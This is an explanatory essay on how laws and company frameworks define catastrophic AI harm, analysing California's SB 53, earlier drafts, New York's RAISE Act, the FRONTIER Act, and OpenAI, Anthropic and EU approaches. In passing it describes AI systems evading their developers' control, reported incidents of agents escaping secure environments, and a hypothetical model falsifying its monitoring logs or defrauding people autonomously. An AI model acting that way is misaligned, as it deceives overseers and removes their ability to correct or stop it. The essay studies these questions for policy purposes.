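# Defining the catastrophic harms that AI governance should prevent when future capabilities are uncertain

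## What a definition of catastrophic harm has to do

AI governance consists of the laws, treaties, standards and company policies with which governments and developers try to control how people build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2023, a growing share of it has concerned catastrophes. In November of that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in the United Kingdom, agreeing that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Anyone who writes a rule against such harm has to define it, which is difficult because most of the harms usually listed (a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, an AI system that nobody can stop) have not happened, and the models that might cause them may not exist yet.

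### Basic terms

The rules mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A general-purpose model can write text, produce software, answer questions about biology and operate a computer, whereas a narrow one only plays chess or ranks search results. Because the most capable models change over time, lawmakers need a way to specify which models they mean. They usually set a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

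People mix up hazard, harm and risk in ordinary speech. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which over 100 experts contributed, defines a hazard as any event or activity that could cause harm, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Its glossary does not define harm, but gives death and injury as examples. In these terms, releasing a model that can teach a novice to grow a dangerous virus is a hazard, and a resulting outbreak would be the harm. The risk depends on how likely the outbreak is and how many people it would kill.

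CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds a link between the AI system and the damage, a component that matters a good deal in law. If a child runs up a bill by dialling an expensive number at random on a phone with a built-in AI assistant, that link is missing because the assistant played no part in the call.

A definition of catastrophic harm has to establish how severe a harm must be to count. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank CNAS, grades crises by how well a state can cope. Emergencies call for a local response and disasters for a regional one. A catastrophe requires a response from the highest levels of the state and is at first unmanageable or mismanaged. An existential event would overwhelm every state and end in the collapse of civilisation or in extinction. Legislators tend to set a numerical threshold instead, such as 50 people dead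 or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, and define catastrophic risk as the chance of a harm above it. The two approaches can classify the same event differently. A functioning state can usually manage a fire that kills 51 people, so the legal threshold for "catastrophic" may be some way below the ordinary one.

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a person, or an AI system acting on its own, could cause a given harm. For a biological attack, the steps are roughly choosing an agent, obtaining it, growing it, and releasing it. At each step, an analyst can ask how much an AI model would help compared with the tools already available, which specialists call uplift. Threat models are useful because they break a vague fear into separate questions, some of which researchers can answer by experiment.

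Analysts also sort harms by how they come about. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, found that the field divided them into misuse, where a person uses AI for bad ends, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They proposed a third, structural kind, in which technology changes the situation people are in. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one prominent though disputed account of the war's origins, the railways' interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

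The boundaries between these categories are blurry. CSET attributes the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in 2018 to a model that struggled to recognise jaywalkers, which makes it an accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe find that the car detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking under pressure to impress a new chief executive with their unit's progress. The category of the crash therefore depends on how far back along the causal chain one looks. A rule-maker who considers only the most immediate cause will regulate the model without addressing the pressure on the engineers.

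Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its developer's or user's authority and they cannot readily stop or correct it. It is usually grouped with accidents, and Bengio and colleagues list it under "malfunctions". Their third category, "systemic risks", covers harms from the spread of AI through society, such as job losses, but the European Union's AI Act uses the same phrase for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

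### Four jobs

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the legal think tank LawAI, explains that a definition in legislation sets the scope of the law and the authority of the agency that enforces it. If a law leaves a term undefined, courts in many countries will give it its ordinary meaning, which may not be what the experts who proposed it meant.

A definition of catastrophic harm from frontier AI can serve four purposes. Lawmakers have to decide which companies have duties, what those companies must test for, and which events they must report. Lawmakers may also want to set the conditions under which the government can block a model.

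California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has separate definitions for the first three. Under the act's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), duties depend on training compute and are heavier for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year. Those larger developers must assess "catastrophic risk", which has a severity threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which can be an injury to one person.

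The best example of the fourth job is a draft federal bill that the AI developer Anthropic has circulated, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays a Politico story of October 2026. The government could block a model only for a "foreseeable, imminent" risk above the same two figures, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls.

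One definition would not serve all four uses well, because a trigger low enough for reporting is too low for suspending models. Suppose a model in routine use inside a company begins to falsify the logs that engineers use to monitor it, and the engineers catch it within the hour, before anyone is hurt. If the law required reports only of harms above 50 casualties, the regulator would not learn of the problem until it caused a disaster. California's reporting definition would require the company to report the episode within 15 days if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A false alarm under that rule leads only to some paperwork, but if the same trigger let an official suspend models, one harmless, corrected episode could take a product away from millions of people.

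The FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, would combine duties tiered by developer size, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk in a single statute, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CNA reported that Congress had not passed any federal AI law as of mid-October.

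### Risk and uncertainty

Many of these dangers are not risks in the strict sense. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. A person who faces risk knows the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a dice player does and as an insurer very nearly does with house fires. A person who faces uncertainty may be able to list the outcomes but has no sound way to put numbers on them. For example, a particular armed group either will or will not attempt a biological attack in the next five years, but there are no frequency data from which to calculate the probability. Deep uncertainty is worse still, because experts cannot agree on the probabilities, or cannot agree on what the possible outcomes are.

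Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, uses this distinction to criticize the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into tiers from "unacceptable" risk down to "minimal". Risk conventionally means probability multiplied by impact, a formula that suits mechanical problems, where engineers know what they want and can measure how reliable each part is. Fry finds it unclear how anyone calculated the probabilities behind the tiers. For some AI systems, Fry argues, both the harms and their likelihood are unknown, so calling them risks implies more precision than there is. Drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, Fry adds that someone has to decide which outcomes are undesirable and how to rank them, with no common scale for comparing, say, the loss of biodiversity with poverty.

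Fry seems right that the arithmetic is missing, but the conclusion that "risk" is therefore the wrong word for such cases is harder to accept. A regulator can have good grounds for ranking one danger above another without a number for either, and a threat model often contains measurable steps even when the whole chain cannot be measured. Without the arithmetic, though, developers and courts will have to estimate risk by judgement when a statute covers only a "foreseeable and material risk", as California's does.

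### Three things nobody knows

The most discussed unknown is what future models will be able to do. Bengio and colleagues report that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so the half-hour figure is already old. They think progress through 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. Abilities also advance unevenly. The same systems that excel at graduate-level science questions have failed to count the objects in a picture.

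Expert assessments go out of date quickly under these conditions. The same authors judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for a loss of control with no clear path back. By October, CNA was describing security incidents in which agents had escaped their developers' control. These are different claims, and the second does not refute the first, but a legislator who had read only the February assessment would have had little reason to expect such incidents.

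The second unknown is whether anyone will use the ability to do harm, and the evidence on this differs a lot between fields. Bengio and colleagues document that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations. The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, but it remains hard to tell how much the need for laboratories, ingredients and practical skill still holds attackers back. Accidents and loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, so the corresponding question is how the system will behave once it has the ability to cause it.

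A definition of catastrophic harm also has to account for society's resilience, its ability to absorb a shock, adapt and recover. AI could strengthen or weaken that resilience. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which helps defenders if the software's owner runs the agent first but could otherwise help attackers. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. AI may also affect resilience less directly. CNAS warns that AI tools can degrade the public information a state relies on in a crisis, so the technology could both start an emergency and weaken the response.

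These unknowns compound. As a rough illustration, suppose the expected damage from one kind of attack is the chance that a model has the ability, times the chance that someone uses it, times the damage that society's defences fail to prevent. If each estimate could be ten times too low, the product could be a thousand times too low. Developers' own tests mainly help estimate the first factor, and they do so imperfectly.

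### Too narrow or too broad

A drafter can respond with a narrow definition that sets a severity threshold and names a few kinds of harm, called enumerated risks. Developers then know what to test for, and judges know what to look for. But the definition doesn't cover harms that nobody thought to list.

A definition meant to prevent new harms has to include some that have not happened yet, even though the evidence is firmest for those that have. CSET arranges harms on a scale from those that have occurred, through probable and implied ones, to speculative ones. Speculative harms depend on capabilities that do not exist, and nobody is yet exposed to them. CSET argues that regulators' work will quickly become obsolete if they consider only existing systems. Many of the catastrophes in this field are towards the speculative end of the scale, at least in their worst forms.

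Lists of catastrophic harms do grow, often after an incident has already happened. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework for federal AI standards. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the framework's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, loss of human control and, as a separate item, autonomous agents that escape secure testing environments. The last item seems to be a response to the incidents of the preceding months.

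Numerical thresholds also become outdated. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" and set the initial threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As computers got faster, officials had to revise the threshold six times within a decade, but the controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from American adversaries. LawAI uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases like this, where a legal term used as a proxy for a law's purpose stops matching that purpose.

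The alternative is to define catastrophe broadly. A legislature could enact the description in CNAS, which is large-scale loss of life or economic vitality from an event that requires the highest levels of state response and is at first unmanageable. That would cover a financial meltdown caused by AI trading, which the California list leaves out, and probably many harms that nobody has imagined. But an engineer cannot test for "unmanageable". Whether an outbreak is unmanageable depends partly on who is managing it, so the same event might be a catastrophe in one country and only a disaster in its neighbour. An official with the power to block models under this definition would also have very wide discretion, enough to halt a product on a hunch or approve a dangerous one.

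Waiting for better evidence before settling on a definition leaves people exposed in the meantime, but early rules may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". SCAI's *Mitigating Catastrophic Risks & Ongoing Harms*, a discussion paper from a Singapore conference on AI, anticipates difficulty in agreeing on what a "catastrophe" is. It suggests asking of each risk what its warning signs are, who should watch for them, who decides whether the risk is worth taking, and how to recover if prevention fails. People could make progress on those questions without agreeing on a definition, but a company would still need one to know whether it is breaking the law.

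## How a statute defines catastrophic risk, clause by clause

Most American definitions of catastrophic AI risk now resemble the one in California's SB 53. New York has adopted the same definition, and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in July 2026, copies most of it.

In AGORA's copy of the California act, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a harm of a certain size. The harm must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. It must also arise from a "single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

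- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight, in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition creates no duties on its own, and the act sets no penalty for causing a catastrophe as such. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the act requires, misleads the public about catastrophic risks, or doesn't follow the risk management framework it must publish.

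### Size and conduct together

Some summaries present the size of the harm and the model's conduct as alternatives. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts them in a single list of four items joined by "or", so a risk would count if it could kill 50 people or if the model could give expert help with a weapon. On that reading, a model would pose a catastrophic risk if it helped a poisoner kill one person with a chemical weapon, or if its bad advice to a railway caused a crash with 60 deaths.

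Neither counts under the act, because the harm and the conduct must both be present. The list of conduct follows the words "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model doing any of the following", so it describes the incident that has to cause the harm. The state legislature's analysts read it the same way. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, sets out the two sizes of harm and then explains that such harm must arise from an incident in which the model does one of the listed things.

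Even careful summaries contain smaller errors. The committee's synopsis mentions "more than 50 deaths" and leaves out serious injuries. Gluck, in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, writes "50+", although an attack that harms exactly 50 people does not meet the threshold.

The grammar leaves one real doubt about what the phrase "arising from a single incident" modifies. It comes directly after the words about property, without a comma, and American courts sometimes apply a trailing phrase only to the item right before it. If a court did that here, the list of conduct would limit only property damage, and any material risk of 51 deaths from a frontier model would be catastrophic. The committee's reading is much more plausible, because otherwise the clause about chemical and biological weapons would apply only to attacks on property. The FRONTIER Act adds a comma, which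 removes the doubt.

Because the definition requires both parts, it excludes disasters of any size that happen in other ways. Suppose a hospital chain uses a frontier model to calculate drug doses, the model makes an error, and 60 patients die. A human who made the same error would be careless but not normally a murderer, and the model has not evaded anyone's control. In its findings at the start of the act, the legislature names "malfunctions" as a source of catastrophic risk, but the definition does not cover an ordinary malfunction like this one.

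### From the developer's work to the harm

The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually ask what a reasonable person in the same position would have foreseen, so a developer probably could not make a risk unforeseeable by declining to test for it. It is harder to determine what counts as "material". Suppose a developer estimates that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is one death a year, but the attack itself would far exceed the act's threshold for harm. The text does not settle whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack is material.

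The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to this kind of vagueness in the act's whistleblower protections, which let employees report a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The business groups considered these terms subjective and wanted a clear rule instead. They are right that people will disagree about the terms, but a fixed probability threshold would help only if developers could estimate the probabilities, and for most of these harms they cannot.

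The statute requires two causal links. The first is between the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model and the harm. The list includes storage because a thief could copy a model from the developer's servers, and use because a developer could run a dangerous model internally without releasing it. The second link is the model's own conduct in the incident.

"Materially contribute" is a fairly undemanding standard. New York's legislature first passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with a stricter one, which the state dropped before the governor signed the law. Under the stricter standard, Gluck explains, the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and those activities had to be a "substantial factor" in it. The difference matters when misuse is rare. If 200 million people use a model and one of them relies on it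 for one of several difficult steps in planning a biological attack, the model has contributed materially. But the attack was hardly a probable consequence of releasing the model, since almost everybody else used it for something harmless. A developer could have made that argument about nearly any attack by a lone user, so the weapons clause would rarely have applied.

The "single incident" requirement excludes harm that accumulates from many small events, but the act does not define an incident. An explosion clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether a month in which an AI agent empties accounts at several banks counts as one incident. Courts must construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours treating the month as one incident. But the bill's wording was once broader. It read "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer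 Protection analysed it for a hearing on 16 July 2025, in an earlier document also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)*. A court that knows the legislature removed "scheme, or course of conduct" will be reluctant to read those words back in.

### What the exclusions remove

The act excludes risks from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, its term for a general-purpose model trained on broad data. This exclusion reflects the idea of marginal risk. After vetoing an earlier bill, Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which advised lawmakers to ask whether AI models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines.

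How this clause applies depends largely on the word "form". Suppose the information needed to make a nerve agent is scattered across 30 chemistry papers, and a model assembles it into a protocol and then helps the user work out why a step failed. The protocol and the help were not public, even though the facts were. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection contrasted a search engine, which can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can combine that information and guide the user. On that reasoning, the assembled protocol should count under the definition.

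The exclusion is limited in two other ways. First, another foundation model does not count as a source, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot would have given the same answer. Second, the exclusion covers only information, so it does not apply when a model attacks a network by itself, even if the attack code was already on the internet.

The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government," which presumably protects military and intelligence work. State and foreign governments are not exempt. The act also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This mostly repeats the main clause, but it should reassure a developer whose model played only a minor part, such as translating a hacking tool's menus.

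Losses in the value of shares do not count as property damage. This is sensible, since investors can cut a large bank's market value by $1 billion within an hour of hearing about a minor breach. It is less clear whether other financial losses count. "Property" includes intangible property, but the act does not specify whether that covers revenue a business loses while its systems are down, which could be most of the loss from many cyberattacks.

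The act contains a second, slightly wider definition for whistleblowers. It has the same thresholds and list of conduct, but it applies to foundation models in general, including those below the compute threshold for frontier models. An employee at a frontier developer can therefore raise concerns about a smaller model even though the company has no duty to publish an assessment of it.

### Earlier drafts and later copies

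State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier tried to regulate AI through the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Both houses passed that bill in August 2024. It would have regulated models that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

SB 1047 defined an outcome, "critical harm", and dealt with probability separately. A developer could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The bill named three kinds:

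- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried them out or gave precise instructions for them;
- the same level of harm from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence in a human.

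A fourth clause covered "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity, which filled gaps in the other clauses. For instance, the weapons clause had no dollar threshold, so an anthrax release that closed a city centre and cost billions to clean up, but killed nobody, could have counted only under the fourth clause. Like "mass casualties", comparable severity was left undefined, so a developer could not know in advance which other harms an official or a court would find comparable.

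Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He did not criticise the bill's definition of critical harm in his veto message, and he agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

SB 53 defined catastrophic risk more broadly in July 2025 than it does now. The July draft had a higher casualty threshold, at more than 100 people, but its list of "dangerous capabilities" included the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". It also covered extortion, theft and any serious or violent felony that a model carried out with "limited" human intervention. By 5 September, the casualty threshold had fallen to 50, which widened the definition, but almost every other change narrowed it.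 The bill dropped the words "or assist", required a model to act with "no meaningful" human oversight, and reduced the serious and violent felonies to murder and assault. An AI agent that burned down $2 billion worth of empty warehouses would have fitted the July definition, but it probably does not fit the September one unless it started the fires through a cyberattack or had escaped control.

The reporting rules also changed. In the July version, any theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, was reportable. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, told the San Francisco Public Press in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that someone with full control of a stolen model can train its safeguards away. Under the final act, a theft is reportable only after it results in death or injury, which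 is too late to help prevent such tampering.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes the narrower definition to the need to address opponents' concerns. The change is still odd, because SB 1047 used a broad definition even though it imposed heavy duties, including a ban on releasing some models. SB 53 could have used a broader definition, since it mostly requires developers to publish and report.

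New York followed a similar path. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it, centered on "critical harm" and would have required developers to report incidents that showed an increased risk of it, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on 19 December 2025. Gluck finds its definitions of catastrophic risk and of a reportable incident identical to California's, so any gaps in California's definitions also exist in New York's.

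The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act from the Office of Rep. Trahan groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related frontier-safety statutes. The three laws could still treat a difficult case differently, since the loss of two words from the cyberattack clause was enough to change the result under California's law.

The same summary lists all three as targets of the federal bill's preemption clause, which would stop states from imposing new catastrophic-risk transparency, audit and incident-reporting obligations on developers. If Congress passed the bill, its definition would therefore matter more than any state's. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), keeps California's thresholds, single-incident requirement and exclusions. In the weapons clause, it adds "cyber weapon" to the list and replaces "expert-level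 assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

The second change makes coverage depend on whether the help is available elsewhere instead of whether it is expert-level. For example, a model might tell a novice which chemical suppliers fail to check their customers. No expert chemist would regard that as expert-level help, but the novice could not have looked it up, so the federal wording would cover it more clearly than California's.

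The bill also restores some of the reporting duties that California dropped, by requiring reports of weight theft and loss of control even when no one is injured. For the largest developers, licensed outside assessors would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model over a present or impending catastrophic risk. Both decisions need firmer estimates than a published framework does, but the bill's definition is no more precise about probability than California's.

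### Where 50 and $1 billion come from

The public record contains very little justification for either number. In a committee hearing, when the figure was still 100, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Wiener, "I don't know where you'd get a hundred? That seems like a lot." Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, later told the San Francisco Public Press that officials had to make companies understand the consequences of large-scale events, and that "We had to pick a number." When the Public Press asked who had made individual edits to the bill and why, the senator's staff said they could not answer.

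In its July analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives one reason for a high threshold, that it limits the law to "the most dire situations". That does not explain why the threshold should be 100 rather than 50 or 500. The committee's argument from marginal risk is about the list of conduct, and it only partly supports that list. The analysts claim that everything on the list once required expert knowledge. This makes sense for pathogens and malicious code, but evading a developer's control was never a human skill that AI has made easier.

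The two figures imply an exchange rate between casualties and property damage. With thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion, one person killed or seriously injured was equivalent to $10 million in property damage. Halving the casualty figure without changing the dollar figure doubled that to $20 million, and nobody seems to have argued for either rate. SB 1047 set its property threshold at $500 million and would have adjusted it for inflation every year. SB 53 has no such adjustment, so its property threshold will slowly fall in real terms. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $740 million buys today.

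The San Francisco Public Press calculated a third rate, $20,000 per life, by dividing the maximum penalty of $1 million by 50 people. This is a misreading of the act, because the penalty is for failures to publish, report, tell the truth or follow a framework, not for deaths, which California's general law on wrongful death still covers.

Other definitions set far higher thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One survey of experts uses a threshold of a million deaths, and one philosopher's definition of catastrophe starts at 100 million, two million times California's figure.

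These thresholds serve different purposes. A researcher can set a survey's threshold as high as they like because respondents only have to imagine the deaths, but a threshold of a million deaths would be useless for triggering incident reports. A company deciding which capabilities justify its most expensive safeguards has some reason to set its threshold above 50 casualties, since plenty of ordinary technologies can cause harm on that scale. But OpenAI probably could not tell from a test whether a model would help to kill 5,000 people or 51. A model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent has much the same ability in both cases, and the death toll depends on how much the novice makes and where he releases it.

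Before any harm has occurred, then, the exact number matters less than one might expect from the argument about it. California can also set a low threshold because its definition lists the conduct that counts. Without that list, a threshold of 50 casualties would include railway crashes and factory fires. The list limits the definition to events that would alarm people at half the size. The number does matter after an event, when a developer has to decide whether the harm was large enough to report.

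### Three invented cases

Three examples show how the clauses work together. In the first, a small group uses a frontier model's expert guidance, which is not available elsewhere, to make a nerve agent and release it in a railway station, killing 12 people and seriously injuring 45. In the second, a model running without meaningful human oversight defrauds a thousand people in separate incidents, taking $1.5 billion in total. In the third, human hackers choose the targets and direct every stage of an attack on a power grid, while a frontier model writes the malicious code. The attack causes $2 billion in property damage.

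Assuming that each risk was foreseeable and material and that the model contributed materially, the question is whether each definition covers that kind of event.

| Law or bill | Chemical attack | Thousand frauds | Human-directed cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the model's instructions were precise |
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | No | Yes, if they form one scheme | Yes |
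| SB 53 (enacted 2025) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| RAISE Act as amended (enacted 2025) | Yes | Probably not | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | Yes | Probably not | Probably |

Whether the chemical attack qualifies depends on whether its 12 deaths and 45 injuries are added together. The more natural reading of "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" counts everyone who suffered either, which makes 57, though a determined lawyer might argue that the deaths or the injuries alone must exceed 50. A total of 57 is enough for the enacted laws and the federal bill, but it would not have been enough for the July draft. Under SB 1047, the answer depended on whether 57 victims are "mass casualties". Most people would think so, but a developer reading the bill could not have been certain.

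If seven of the injured had caught an earlier train, the total would be 50 and the attack would fall outside California's definition, even though the attackers and the model had done the same things. The developer might then have nothing to report. The act requires reports of harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and the developer could argue that no such risk had materialised because too few people were hurt. An official could reply that the risk was catastrophic on the morning of the attack and that the attackers were less effective than they might have been. The official's argument seems to me to fit the purpose of the act better, but the developer's is closer to its wording.

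The frauds meet two of the three tests in the California act. A model that swindles people without human oversight is committing theft by false pretense, and the losses total more than $1 billion. The frauds probably fail the third test, which requires a single incident, because each victim lost $1.5 million in a separate deception. The developer's position would be weaker if one agent had carried out all thousand frauds in an afternoon, because people might well call that one incident. Under the July draft, the speed would not have mattered if the frauds belonged to one scheme, and SB 1047 had no single-incident clause.

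Some clause of this kind is justified because hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, and their unrelated petty frauds could add up to $1 billion in a year without any single event that strained the police. But the July wording already excluded those frauds, since crimes by unrelated people do not form a "scheme, or course of conduct". It arguably still covered one model working through a list of victims. The legislature lost this distinction between ordinary crime and something new when it deleted the phrase.

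The cyberattack causes the most financial damage of the three, but the enacted laws do not cover it. California's cyberattack clause requires the absence of meaningful human oversight, and here humans directed every stage. The weapons clause does not mention cyber weapons. The third clause does not apply either, because the model did what its users wanted. Even if they had tricked it into ignoring its safeguards, it would be a stretch to say that it had evaded its developer's control. The same attack would fall outside the definition even if it cost $200 billion.

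This is a serious gap, given that criminals and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. It also fits badly with the reasons legislators received. The July analysis justified the list with the example of a model that writes the code for a virus, which used to take a skilled computer scientist. At that point the bill covered assistance with cyberattacks. By September it covered only attacks that a model carries out more or less alone, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection was still using the same passage to justify the list.

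Someone defending the narrower clause could point out that skilled people carried out very damaging cyberattacks long before they had AI, and that nearly any programming tool helps an attacker to some extent. Under a broader clause, a developer might have to treat every improvement in a model's coding ability as a catastrophic risk. The requirement of a material contribution only partly addresses this worry. It already excludes a model that corrected the spelling in a phishing email, but the ability to write good code is hard to separate from the ability to write good malicious code.

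The FRONTIER Act would probably close the gap by adding cyber weapons, as long as the model's help was not publicly available. The Act does not define "cyber weapon", but code written to disable a power grid should qualify under any ordinary meaning of the phrase. If the model had instead mapped the grid operator's network and found a forgotten password, the hackers might have done the same $2 billion of damage without the model helping to develop or release a weapon.

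## How harms are chosen for the list

Cyberattacks directed by humans were removed from California's list during negotiations over the bill, and the legislature never published a criterion that excluded them. Some developers and the European Union give general reasons for including some harms and excluding others. These reasons overlap considerably but lead to different lists.

### Two companies' tests

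Anthropic's June policy framework (Anthropic, 2026), written mainly for the US federal government, would have large developers test their models for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Anthropic chose these because it considers the potential harm severe, difficult to reverse, and plausibly enabled by frontier models in the near term.

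An engineered pandemic meets all three conditions, since nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading. A flood of AI-written spam isn't severe enough. A government that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove is a harder case. That would be severe and very hard to reverse, and some people think it could happen soon. The framework's section on scope does not mention it, so a reader can't tell whether it failed one of the conditions or nobody considered it.

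The "near term" condition keeps the list short, but it also means a harm is added only when the models that could cause it are close, which may leave little time to develop tests. Anthropic expects the list to change as people learn more about what frontier models can do.

Anthropic also recommends a definition of catastrophic risk in line with California's, but that definition doesn't quite match its four categories. Suppose a model helps someone make a nerve agent that kills 60 people. California's definition covers chemical weapons, so the developer would have to report the attack. The four categories, however, include biological weapons but not chemical ones, so the developer would have had no clear duty to test beforehand whether its model could help make a nerve agent.

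OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a longer test. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which the company measures at each major release and prepares safeguards for, if the risk meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely track the potential for that harm;
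- severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage;
- net new: the same attackers could not have done it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021;
- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once it is under way.

Three categories currently pass: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. They come from the framework's second version, dated April 2025. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) announced that the company would revise the framework, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied it to a new model in September.

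The fixed date in the "net new" criterion is useful because if OpenAI compared each model with others on the market, a dangerous ability would stop counting as new once a rival released it. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' safety policies and found that several measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. California's act avoids a similar problem by not counting other foundation models as public sources of information.

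Measurability is an odd criterion because it depends on the state of testing rather than on how dangerous something is. A nuclear explosion is as severe and irreversible as anything on OpenAI's list, but the company puts nuclear and radiological weapons among its "Research Categories", which it studies without tracking them fully. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate May 2026 document written to meet legal requirements, explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It adds that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, which a chatbot can't supply. The need for these materials may be a good reason for OpenAI to worry less about nuclear weapons, but it is separate from the difficulty of testing.

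### The European approach

The EU's AI Act starts from what it is meant to protect. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the businesses that build on its model.

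This definition doesn't specify a number of deaths or list any weapons. Discrimination on a large enough scale could qualify because of its effect on fundamental rights, although it would never meet California's definition. The drawback, as with CNAS's broad description of a catastrophe, is that engineers have nothing definite to test for.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI makes the definition more concrete by naming four systemic risks that every signatory with a model in this class must assess: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the features that guide the choice of risks, including a link to advanced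 capabilities, significant impact, speed, a tendency to compound or cascade, difficulty of reversal, and "asymmetric impact", which roughly means that a few people or events can do outsized damage.

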